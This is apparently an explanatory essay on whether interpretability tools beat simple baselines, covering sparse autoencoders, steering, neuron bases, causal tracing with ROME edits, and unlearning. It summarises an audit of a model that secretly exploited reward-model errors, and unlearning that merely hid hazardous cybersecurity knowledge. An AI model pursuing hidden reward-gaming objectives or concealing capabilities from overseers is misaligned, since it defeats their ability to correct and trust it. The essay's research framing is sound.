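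The SAEs had been trained on general text and not on the model's own chat replies, so the team wondered whether this explained the gap. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half of it. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data was no better than fine-tuning.

Some of the loss seems to have come from information the SAEs discarded. The team trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the real activations. With the original SAEs, this lowered the probe's score by 0.0018 on familiar requests and by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on shifted ones. The discarded information evidently mattered little until the requests changed, so a test on familiar requests alone would have missed almost all of this drop.

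It is less clear why a few latents weren't enough. Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, so even a perfect SAE would have no latent for it. Or Gemma may have such a concept that the SAEs failed to learn. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell which, and they became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on changed data. Both explanations lead to the same choice for someone who wants a detector.

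The team also noticed a problem with the usual measure of interpretability, which samples latents at random and averages how well their labels fit. The latents that are active most often can be among the least clear. Suppose 990 latents have clear labels and are each active on one token in a thousand, while ten vague ones are each active on half of all tokens. A random sample would look about 99% clear, but a user examining a typical token would see about one clear latent and five vague ones.

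### Gains that vanished against better baselines

One task could have been a bad match for SAEs, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 113. Each task was a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had run on the front page or whether the second half of a passage followed logically from the first.

For each task, they ranked the latents by how much their average strength differed between the "yes" and "no" examples, then trained a probe on the top 16 or 128. The comparison imitates a practitioner who already has five standard methods for training a probe. The practitioner tries all five, keeps the one that performs best on validation data, and measures its performance on test data. The practitioner then repeats this with SAE probes added to the options. If SAEs are useful, the second test result should be better.

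With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse, which can happen because a method sometimes wins on validation data by luck. This didn't surprise Kantamneni and colleagues, who expected SAEs to help when data was scarce or unbalanced, when some labels were wrong, or when the test data differed from the training data, so they tested those conditions too. With scarce or unbalanced data, the practitioner chose SAE probes on up to 40 tasks, but the average result didn't improve. For the other two conditions, the validation data would have been misleading, so they compared an SAE probe directly with a standard linear probe. The SAE probe did no better with wrong labels. It often did worse on the eight tasks where they could test changed data, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures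 with cartoon characters.

Readable labels did help explain some of these failures. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the eight latents that differed most included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for materials used in scientific experiments. When Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model judge which latents were relevant and dropped the others, AUROC on the changed data rose by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another.

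Kantamneni and colleagues hoped to find an advantage for SAEs, and several times they thought they had. Their first probes used the activations for only the last token of each text. When they let SAE probes use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, the share of tasks on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The baselines still used only the last token, though, and when the researchers added one that could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology, also by taking the highest activation across a text. A better baseline might have removed that advantage too.

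Newer SAE designs didn't do significantly better than older ones on these tasks, even though they scored better on reconstruction, the proxy metric researchers had spent much of two years improving.

Kantamneni and colleagues can fairly be criticized for using the same layer of the model for every task, the one where the baselines did best. If a concept is spread out at that layer but concentrated at another, a probe limited to 16 latents is hurt more than one that can combine thousands of numbers. SAEs might do better in a test across many layers, though the existing results consistently favor the baselines.

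### Steering compared with asking

People also hoped that SAEs would improve control. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing SAE steering with other methods, which the Golden Gate Claude demonstration had not done. For each of several hundred concepts, the researchers tried to get a Gemma 2 model to work the concept into its answers to ordinary requests. They used SAE latents, several other kinds of steering, fine-tuning, and a prompt that another language model had written.

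A language model then gave each answer a score from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, how well it dealt with the request, and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*)

Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give an overall score of 3/(0.5 + 1 + 1), or 1.2. If any score is zero, the overall score is set to zero. An answer that talked fluently about a bridge but ignored the question would therefore score zero, which seems right for a test of control.

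Prompting scored highest on control, averaging about 0.9. The best fine-tuning method averaged about 0.7, and SAEs averaged less than 0.2. SAEs also did worse at detecting the concepts, where the best methods included a simple probe whose weights are the difference between two average activations. The concepts came from the labels of SAE latents, so missing latents can't explain the SAEs' poor results.

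SAE steering may have performed poorly because of how latents were labelled. Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the text that activates it, which can differ from the text it makes the model write. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, instead chose latents by their effect on the model's output. This improved SAE steering two- or threefold and made it competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples, though prompting still takes less work than any of these methods.

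Later work at Anthropic found that latents with similar labels can differ in their steering effects. The researchers collected ten groups of latents whose short descriptions looked alike. In each group, only one of the three to five latents had a steering effect on a given prompt. For a prompt asking the colour of a sapphire, for instance, three latents all seemed to be about blue, but closer inspection showed that one was not specific to blue. The researchers picked these groups because they were confusing, so they don't show how often this happens. Labels can also misdescribe the inputs that activate a latent. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) is named after a coffee latent that also activates on coffins, so using it to count mentions of coffee would give wrong counts.

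Steering with an SAE assumes that a direction stands for a concept and that moving further along it produces more of that concept. This assumption may be wrong. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but, when added together, steered the model towards a third, unrelated task. Hewitt designed these vectors to violate the assumption, so they don't prove that SAE latents violate it too, but they do mean that a test at one strength is weak evidence about another.

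Prompting isn't always an option. If you want to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, telling it that this isn't a test may make it more suspicious. Steering is a natural alternative in such cases, though *AxBench* says little about them. Companies can use prompts to ask for most of what they want from a chatbot.

Researchers compared SAEs with simple baselines much sooner than they did attribution maps. They first demonstrated SAEs on language models in 2023, were proposing them for practical jobs by 2024, and began comparing them with simpler methods that same year. Most of the early comparisons covered a single task. Karvonen and co-authors found SAEs better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (short codes for searching text) when labelled data was scarce, while Farrell and colleagues found them worse than baselines at unlearning,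 the removal of dangerous knowledge. Broad comparisons followed in early 2025, less than a year after Golden Gate Claude.

### Whether these were the right tests

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, was glad that people were testing SAEs on practical tasks but thought they had chosen the wrong ones. He argued that even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe on a few of its latents might still do no better than a dense probe on data unlike the training data. In his view, the DeepMind experiment tested the assumption that a classifier works better on new data if it relies on only a few sensible concepts, and that assumption could be false however good the SAE was.

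Nanda answered that detecting harmful intent is a job people care about, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't. He would have been content if SAEs had done almost as well as probes, but the size of the gap bothered him because it suggested that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. He also said that his team had changed course because of several disappointing results and the known faults of SAEs, not just this experiment.

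Marks and Nanda's team were partly addressing different questions. Marks is right that the experiment can't show whether SAEs describe Gemma correctly. But Nanda's team had set out to learn whether SAEs were useful for the job, and it got a clear answer.

Marks also concluded that when a linear probe beats an SAE, people needed interpretability less for that job than they had thought. Someone who trains a probe and uses it only as a classifier isn't interpreting anything, so the result is worse for interpretability as a whole than a loss to another interpretability method would be.

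In 2024, Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for a different task, removing an unwanted cue from a classifier. Suppose you want a classifier that tells professors from nurses by their biographies, but in your training data all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The classifier will probably learn to use gender. If you could collect biographies of female professors and male nurses, you could retrain it. If you can't, ordinary methods can do little, because the data doesn't separate gender from profession. Marks and colleagues had people read the labels of the latents that such a classifier relied on and switch off the ones about gender. This step required someone who could recognise a latent about gender, but no labelled examples.

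Someone later deleted words such as "he" and "she" from the biographies, and that worked well too. Marks accepted that the task was easier than it had looked and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones. He still thought the argument was sound for cases where the unwanted cue isn't a handful of words.

The main disagreement is over how common those cases are. One commenter doubted that they would come up much, since anyone willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could instead use it to make better data. This is surely true for genders and professions. Lies are a more promising example, because researchers have struggled to get labelled lies they can trust. Apollo Research found that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes did, but nobody in that comparison chose latents by hand, so it wasn't the test Marks wanted.

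### Finding faults in the data and in a model

Smith and colleagues reported poor results for SAEs but found them useful for spotting flaws in a dataset. When they looked at which latents best separated harmful from harmless requests in an early version of their data, one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. All the questions were in the harmless set, and the harmful examples were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The team fixed this and some other accidental differences, such as which texts ended in brackets, and doubted that it would have noticed them using linear probes alone.

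An SAE had helped to clean the dense probe's training data. Without that cleaning, the probe might have done worse on the shifted requests, so a fair comparison would give the SAE some credit for the probe's winning score.

How much credit SAEs deserve for finding these flaws depends on whether a simpler method would have found them too. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on two other datasets. One SAE latent picked out wrongly labelled sentences in a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Other latents revealed that, in a dataset of human and AI texts, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Both findings were real, but they could also reach them with an ordinary probe, by looking at the texts that activated it most. They found the SAE considerably easier to use, since labels for its latents were already on a public website. They also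 suspected that the probe would miss a flaw that was only the second or third most important difference between two sets of texts.

So for cleaning data, SAEs may save time, which counts for something. (It counts for less if somebody first has to train the SAE, and that can be expensive.)

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known success, an audit of a Claude Haiku model that secretly exploited the errors of reward models. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its internals and training data, and all three found the hidden goal, using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the goal.

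The difference may not be due to SAEs, because the successful teams also had the training data, including the documents about those errors. In a follow-up study, semantic search, which finds documents by meaning instead of exact words, was a good baseline for finding those documents. Marks concluded from this that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised. Since SAEs needed that data to succeed here, the audit doesn't show that they can find a hidden goal from activations alone.

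The audit does support a more modest use of SAEs. One reply to Marks compared them to clustering, an old family of methods that sort data into groups without predefined categories. Analysts use the groups to get ideas, which they then check some other way, and don't expect the groups to be the only correct division of the data. Marks said he had been using SAEs this way all along, and that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model had reason to be disappointed.

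### Using the model's own neurons

All of this assumes that a model's activations need untangling before people can read them. Researchers had a good reason to believe this, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts because those concepts rarely interfere with each other. Otherwise, neurons would have been the obvious units to study. A neuron in a language model computes one number and adds that number, times a fixed list of numbers, to the activations that later layers receive, which is the same arithmetic an SAE's decoder does with a latent.

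Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued in October 2026 that this explanation was wrong. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, but in 2019 helped find the circuit that introduced the idea. In that circuit, an image network seemed to spread a car detector across unrelated dog neurons. On re-examination, nothing later in the network uses that combination to recover the car, so the dog neurons weren't storing a car detector. Cammarata attributes the network's messiness to its architecture. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, made 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none.

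Neurons in language models also look more interpretable than they once did. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave neurons in a small model interpretability scores out of 14, and the median score was 0. Cammarata's preliminary audits of the much larger Qwen3-32B, using better tools, found that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, if you count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About another 7% have two related functions. Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things until you look at how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

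If this is right, a lot of the work on SAEs was unnecessary. Cammarata also found that SAEs mostly learned copies of existing neurons, according to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026). But the essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation has to be before you ignore it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives some independent support. It examines what neurons add to a model's output, and reports that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model is involved in answers about a password-cracking program and about the fourth Gospel, which seem like unrelated jobs, but it adds "John" in both cases.

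*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tested written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A judge given only a neuron's description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active on a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, so even a rough description could score well. For example, a description of a neuron for Colorado could be inexact and still rule out most random passages. Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

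That last result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 models, measuring how many neurons each has to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons has a clear function, 286,000 descriptions are too many for a person to read to explain one token.

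A detector needs only a few good neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as tools on several open models. A Claude agent or a simple search program chose neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and what they added to the output. This required no training or labelled examples. They detected harmful text by reading a neuron's activation, and steered the model by adding the neuron's fixed list of numbers to the model's activations.

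The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, and steered models about as well as methods that need training. Comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. An outside auditor may not have the original model, which limits this use.

But classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than the neurons did, just as a dense probe had beaten DeepMind's SAEs. There is not yet a reason to replace probes with neurons or SAE features when good labels exist. An engineer without good labels can now try the model's neurons first, and train an SAE only if the neurons aren't enough.

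## Does locating a fact in a model show where to edit it?

Model editing changes selected weights, which could let a company correct a wrong fact without retraining the whole model. The best-known editing method came from an attempt to find where a language model stores facts, and its inventors took the method's success as evidence that they had found the right place.

### Tracing the Space Needle

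*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called causal tracing. In one example, GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues call the activations for one token at one layer a state. Each layer adds to a token's state the output of its attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of its MLP, a small network that processes that token alone.

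Causal tracing begins with a normal run, in which the researchers record every state. They then run the prompt again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model loses most of the information about which landmark it is reading about. Finally they repeat the noisy run many times, each time resetting a single state to its recorded value and letting the model compute the rest. If resetting a state brings "Seattle" back, that state carries information the model needs. The size of the effect is

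P("Seattle" with noise and one state restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced a similar prompt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, where noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.301, the effect would be 0.30, about a third of the drop caused by the noise.

Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store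 any fact equally well.

### Moving it to Paris

To test this idea, Meng and colleagues tried to change facts by editing one MLP with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The last step of an MLP multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix *W*. ROME treats *W* as a memory, where the list going in is a key that stands for the subject and the list coming out is a value that contains facts about it.

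To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds the key *k* by averaging the lists that reach *W* at the end of "Space Needle" in about 50 short contexts. It then searches for a value *v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when *v* replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower. ROME then replaces *W* with

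*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k* gives exactly *v*. The matrix *C* records how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text, and using its inverse keeps the change small for other keys.

Suppose keys and values have two numbers each and *C* is the identity matrix, which leaves *k* as it is. If *k* is (1, 0), *W* turns it into (3, 1) and *v* is (5, 0), then Λ is (2, −1), which the edit adds to the output for *k*. A key of (0, 1) doesn't overlap with *k*, so its output stays the same. But a key of (0.5, 1), perhaps for some other tower, overlaps with *k*, so its output shifts unintentionally by (1, −0.5).

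Meng and colleagues built a dataset of false facts called CounterFact, with entries such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. For similar subjects, such as other physicists, the old answer should still win. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

| Method | New answer wins, original prompt | New answer wins, reworded prompt | Old answer wins, similar subjects |
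|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Edits made by fine-tuning either spread to similar subjects or failed on reworded prompts, while ROME did well in both respects. Knowledge neurons, an earlier method that uses feature attribution to choose neurons to edit, hardly changed anything. Fifteen volunteers also read text from the edited models and found that ROME's text was more consistent with the new fact than text from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

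Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at every layer and token position. On average it worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, roughly where tracing had found the strongest effects. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stored facts.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge and says it is not intended for large-scale training, though it also suggests that direct manipulation might be a feasible way to edit models. In October 2022, eight months after that paper, members of the same group published MEMIT, which edits many facts at once and also uses causal tracing to choose its layers. By then researchers had compared ROME with fine-tuning, but nobody had checked fact by fact whether tracing helped to choose the layer.

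### Does a stronger trace mean a better edit?

Hase and colleagues ran that check in January 2023. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. Some seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

For each fact they edited one layer at a time, trying nine layers in all, and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

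(*p*_after − *p*_before) / (1 − *p*_before)

An edit's score is the rise in probability divided by the largest rise possible, so an edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or 0.99. If the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it, edits to layer 6 should score highest on facts with strong traces there. But the correlation between trace strength and edit score at layer 6 was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero.

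Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in edit success was explained by the edited layer and the tracing effect. The layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures need some care because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation in scores for tracing to predict. The choice of layer may also have explained so much of that variation mainly because edits to the last layer did worse. But the conclusion held for reworded prompts and similar subjects, for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for another way of locating facts.

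Hase and colleagues also tested tracing on several easier tasks: erasing a fact, strengthening it, and replacing the right answer with whatever the model had answered under noise. In another task, they trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise, which has little practical use but closely resembles tracing. Across four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain than before, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on the task with noise, and even there an engineer would have got better results by always editing the same early-to-middle layer.

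All this concerns short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights. Larger models or other kinds of knowledge could behave differently.

### How an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Each layer adds to a running total, and the answer depends on the final total. If several layers each add a little evidence for Seattle, one edited layer can add enough evidence for Paris to outweigh them, whether it comes before or after the others. They found this explanation slightly puzzling, because later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones, and rearranging a model's layers arbitrarily does great damage. Meng and colleagues, however, had cited a study in which changing the order of layers made little difference.

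A ROME edit can also succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, because the formula can write any value into any matrix and the search for *v* finds one that produces the new answer from that point in the model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the formula to matrices in a language model with a different architecture. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can influence the answer, but not that the answer was stored there.

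A fact may not have a single location. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these neurons represent something related to the fact. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, it took between 44 and 273 neurons, according to a Chinese news report on their work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

Hase and colleagues defend causal tracing as an answer to a different question. It estimates which states carry information about a fact while the model is answering, whereas an editor needs to know where a change will have the right effect. A trace can therefore be accurate even if an edit succeeds at a layer the trace didn't highlight. Tracing also helped to reveal that the last token of the subject's name matters, and ROME works better on average when it edits there. So tracing may help people choose which token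 to edit, even if it doesn't help them choose a layer.

Meng and colleagues could also reply that they used average traces to choose a single layer for all facts, and never proposed editing each fact where its own trace was strongest. Their conjecture about the middle layers implies that the exact choice shouldn't matter much. But an engineer could find a good default layer without tracing, by editing a few dozen facts at each layer and keeping the layer that works best, so tracing is worth doing only if it beats that baseline.

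Later papers differ on whether to use causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024), published a year after the test by Hase and colleagues, still does. *CounterMoral* (2026), which uses ROME to edit moral judgements, takes the default layer from a software package, "eliminating the need for causal tracing". Using the default is reasonable, because ROME's measured success on CounterFact doesn't depend on why anyone picked the layer.

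The result is a bigger problem for researchers who use edits to confirm a location. Many studies claim to have found the part of a network responsible for some behaviour, then change that part and show that the behaviour changes. Hase and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether changing another part would have worked as well or better. A fairer test would also make the same change in other parts of the network.

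### Consequences and repeated edits

An edit that changes only a model's answer to "Where is the Space Needle?" from Seattle to Paris leaves the model with facts that contradict each other, since a visitor to a Space Needle in Paris would need euros to buy a ticket. Meng and colleagues noticed that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. They also warned that an edited model will generate plausible new facts that are probably false. After the edit about Pierre Curie's work, for example, GPT-2 XL produced the claim that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

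The 2023 benchmark MQuAKE tests the consequences of an edit with multi-hop questions, which require combining the edited fact with others, as the question about euros does. Editing methods that reliably changed the stated fact mostly failed on these questions. Researchers were still working on how far edits should generalise when *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* appeared in October 2026.

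Many early tests also did not show what happens when edits build up. As *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) explains, researchers commonly make one edit, test it, and reload the original model before the next. A company maintaining a live model would keep adding edits to the same copy. Small unwanted changes, like the shift in the other tower's output, can then accumulate, and later edits can overwrite earlier ones.

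*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 4,000 successive edits on two open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. With earlier methods, the models lost many of the edited facts, and their general abilities tended to decline as edits accumulated. The paper proposes a method to prevent this. *HiEdit* (2026) tests up to 20,000 edits on Llama 3 8B. Older methods often produced garbled text or lost facts, especially those edited early on, while HiEdit kept both early and recent edits in the examples shown, though these examples can't show how often it fails.

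HiEdit learns to choose different layers for different facts. This is compatible with what Hase and colleagues found, since the best layer could vary between facts in a way that causal tracing doesn't detect.

By late 2026 people could change single facts reliably, and the newest methods could make thousands of edits to small models with less damage than before. Researchers were still working on keeping models stable under many successive edits, as in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, *More Edits, More Stable* and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (all 2026). Orgad and colleagues count ROME among the tested, practical products of interpretability, but they describe surgical fixes to models in general as not yet fully practical.

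### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Researchers usually judge an edit by whether the model gives the desired answer afterwards, which is how *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) defines efficacy. This test is ambiguous when the aim is to remove knowledge, because a wrong answer could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model still has it but no longer expresses it.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested 23 public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. On a standard test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, some of the models scored close to 25%, no better than guessing among four options. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters A to D and compared the probability each model gave to the text of each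 answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still got the highest probability on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Most of these details come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

The ranking alone isn't conclusive, because the wording of the options might give away some answers even to a model that had never learned the material. Undoing the suppression gave stronger evidence. In a few models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier behaviour brought some of the right answers back to first place, though this may have put back part of what the training had removed. That explanation doesn't fit the results for two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, which had shifted the model's activations in one direction on cybersecurity questions. When the researchers removed only that shift, the share of right answers in first place rose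 from between 32 and 47% to between 72 and 84%. A single direction could hardly contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so they must have been elsewhere in the model.

Some methods, including those that looked most successful on the standard test, had in effect installed a backdoor, so that cybersecurity text disrupted the model's computation. Others let the answer form in the middle layers and suppressed it near the end, partly through a 3- to 50-fold increase in the strength of neurons that are active on all text.

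Outside tests also found hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024) let an attacker fine-tune a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, then asked it about other facts that nobody could work out from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study where changed questions and strategic prompts brought back information that standard tests had suggested was gone. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the highest recovery rate was 84.3% of tests.

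*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that "forgotten" facts were often easier to recover with multi-hop questions than with simple ones. It attributes this to unlearning mainly blocking the direct route to a fact. Editing has a similar problem, since an edited model gives the new answer to the direct question but often fails to apply it to questions about its consequences. In both cases, testing only the direct question will make the change look more thorough than it is.

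These results show that output tests can miss surviving knowledge, and the override explanation gives a reason to expect the same of some edits. They don't show that a ROME edit leaves the old fact intact, because the unlearning methods differ from ROME. Surviving knowledge may not matter to a company that wants its chatbot to stop giving an outdated address, but it matters to one that publishes the weights of a model with hazardous knowledge, because anyone can fine-tune that model.

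Some researchers would rather deal with hazardous knowledge before or during training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that models are not organised in a way that makes knowledge easy to remove precisely afterwards, and that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Anthropic has experimented with GRAM, a training method meant to control who can use a model's dual-use knowledge, but hasn't tried it on its Claude models or at the scale of the largest models. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

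## Which incentives favour early use?

People advocated practical uses for attribution maps, lie-detection probes and SAEs before anyone had compared those uses with simpler methods. The possible reasons include how conferences choose papers, the convenience of ready-made tools, money, legal demands and the fear of deceptive AI. People with these motives are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that a motive changed their technical judgement, because they might have reached the same conclusion without it.

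### What conferences publish

Most interpretability papers at leading machine-learning conferences present a new method. Moshkovitz and colleagues collected 617 papers on explaining models, published at three of these conferences in 2023 and 2024, and had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. In 77% of them, the main contribution was a new method. Only 11% formally defined what an explanation should be, and 11% included a study with users.

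They checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. With so few checks, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors this common probably wouldn't change the finding that most papers propose methods, but they could badly distort the smaller figures. If the language model wrongly answered "yes" for one paper in ten, nearly all of the 11% could be mistakes. In addition, about half of the papers dealt mainly with models designed to be understandable from the start, which don't need a separate method to explain them.

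The lack of user studies matters more for attribution maps, which people have to interpret, than for a probe that raises an alarm by itself.

In the same count, 76% of the papers claimed to demonstrate a practical effect, such as debugging a model or finding a misleading cue it relied on, and 74% compared their method with other ways of explaining models. None of the 20 questions covered comparisons with methods from outside interpretability, such as counting words or reading a transcript. An author can therefore get a paper accepted by showing an application and outperforming other attribution maps, without finding out whether using a map is better than not using one.

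Orgad and colleagues blame publication standards. Reviewers can accept a paper purely because its method is new, without requiring an application, let alone a test of one. Reviewers may even dismiss practical work as "merely engineering". Like Moshkovitz and colleagues, Orgad's group also thinks the field lacks a clear measure of success. They add that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were marked as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer.

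This diagnosis is plausible, but neither paper measures what reviewers reward. The count by Moshkovitz and colleagues covers only accepted papers, and the rejected ones may have proposed new methods just as often. It also has no figure for machine learning as a whole, where new methods are common too. Comparing the reviews of similar papers with and without a practical test would give better evidence. There is a small hint that customs matter, because nearly 20% of the papers in smaller samples from two other conferences, one on computer vision and one on language, included a user study.

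### Tools that are easy to pick up

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used a model explanation method. Twenty-four (70.6%) had used feature attribution, and together they named 16 different techniques. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing a method. Eighteen (52.9%) said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 (47.1%) said it was popular, and only ten (29.4%) mentioned the research behind it.

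Eight people (23.5%) had not checked whether the explanations were faithful to the model. Three weren't sure the explanations were correct, and the other five assumed they were because they matched what they expected. That assumption is risky with attribution maps, since even an edge detector's output can look like a good explanation.

A survey of 34 people gives only rough figures. Even with a random sample, the true share who choose methods for their research backing could be anywhere from about 17% to 46%, and the share who choose them for ease from about 37% to 69%. The sample was not random, and 24 of the respondents worked in universities, compared with six in industry. The survey therefore provides very little evidence about how companies choose their tools.

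Choosing the easy method isn't necessarily careless, because good documentation is a sensible way to decide when nobody has shown which of 16 attribution techniques works best for a job. Another nine respondents had used only models designed to be understandable, and six of them cited research backing, although five also cited ease. These numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with people caring about evidence when it exists.

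Inconvenience can discourage early use. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods require access to a model's weights, familiarity with specialised software and a good understanding of the model's internals. People outside the field rarely adopt such methods, especially when something simpler is available. These barriers are much higher for SAEs than for LIME, which anyone can run on a classifier without access to its internals. They no longer apply to customers once a company runs the SAE itself and sells access to it.

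### Selling steering

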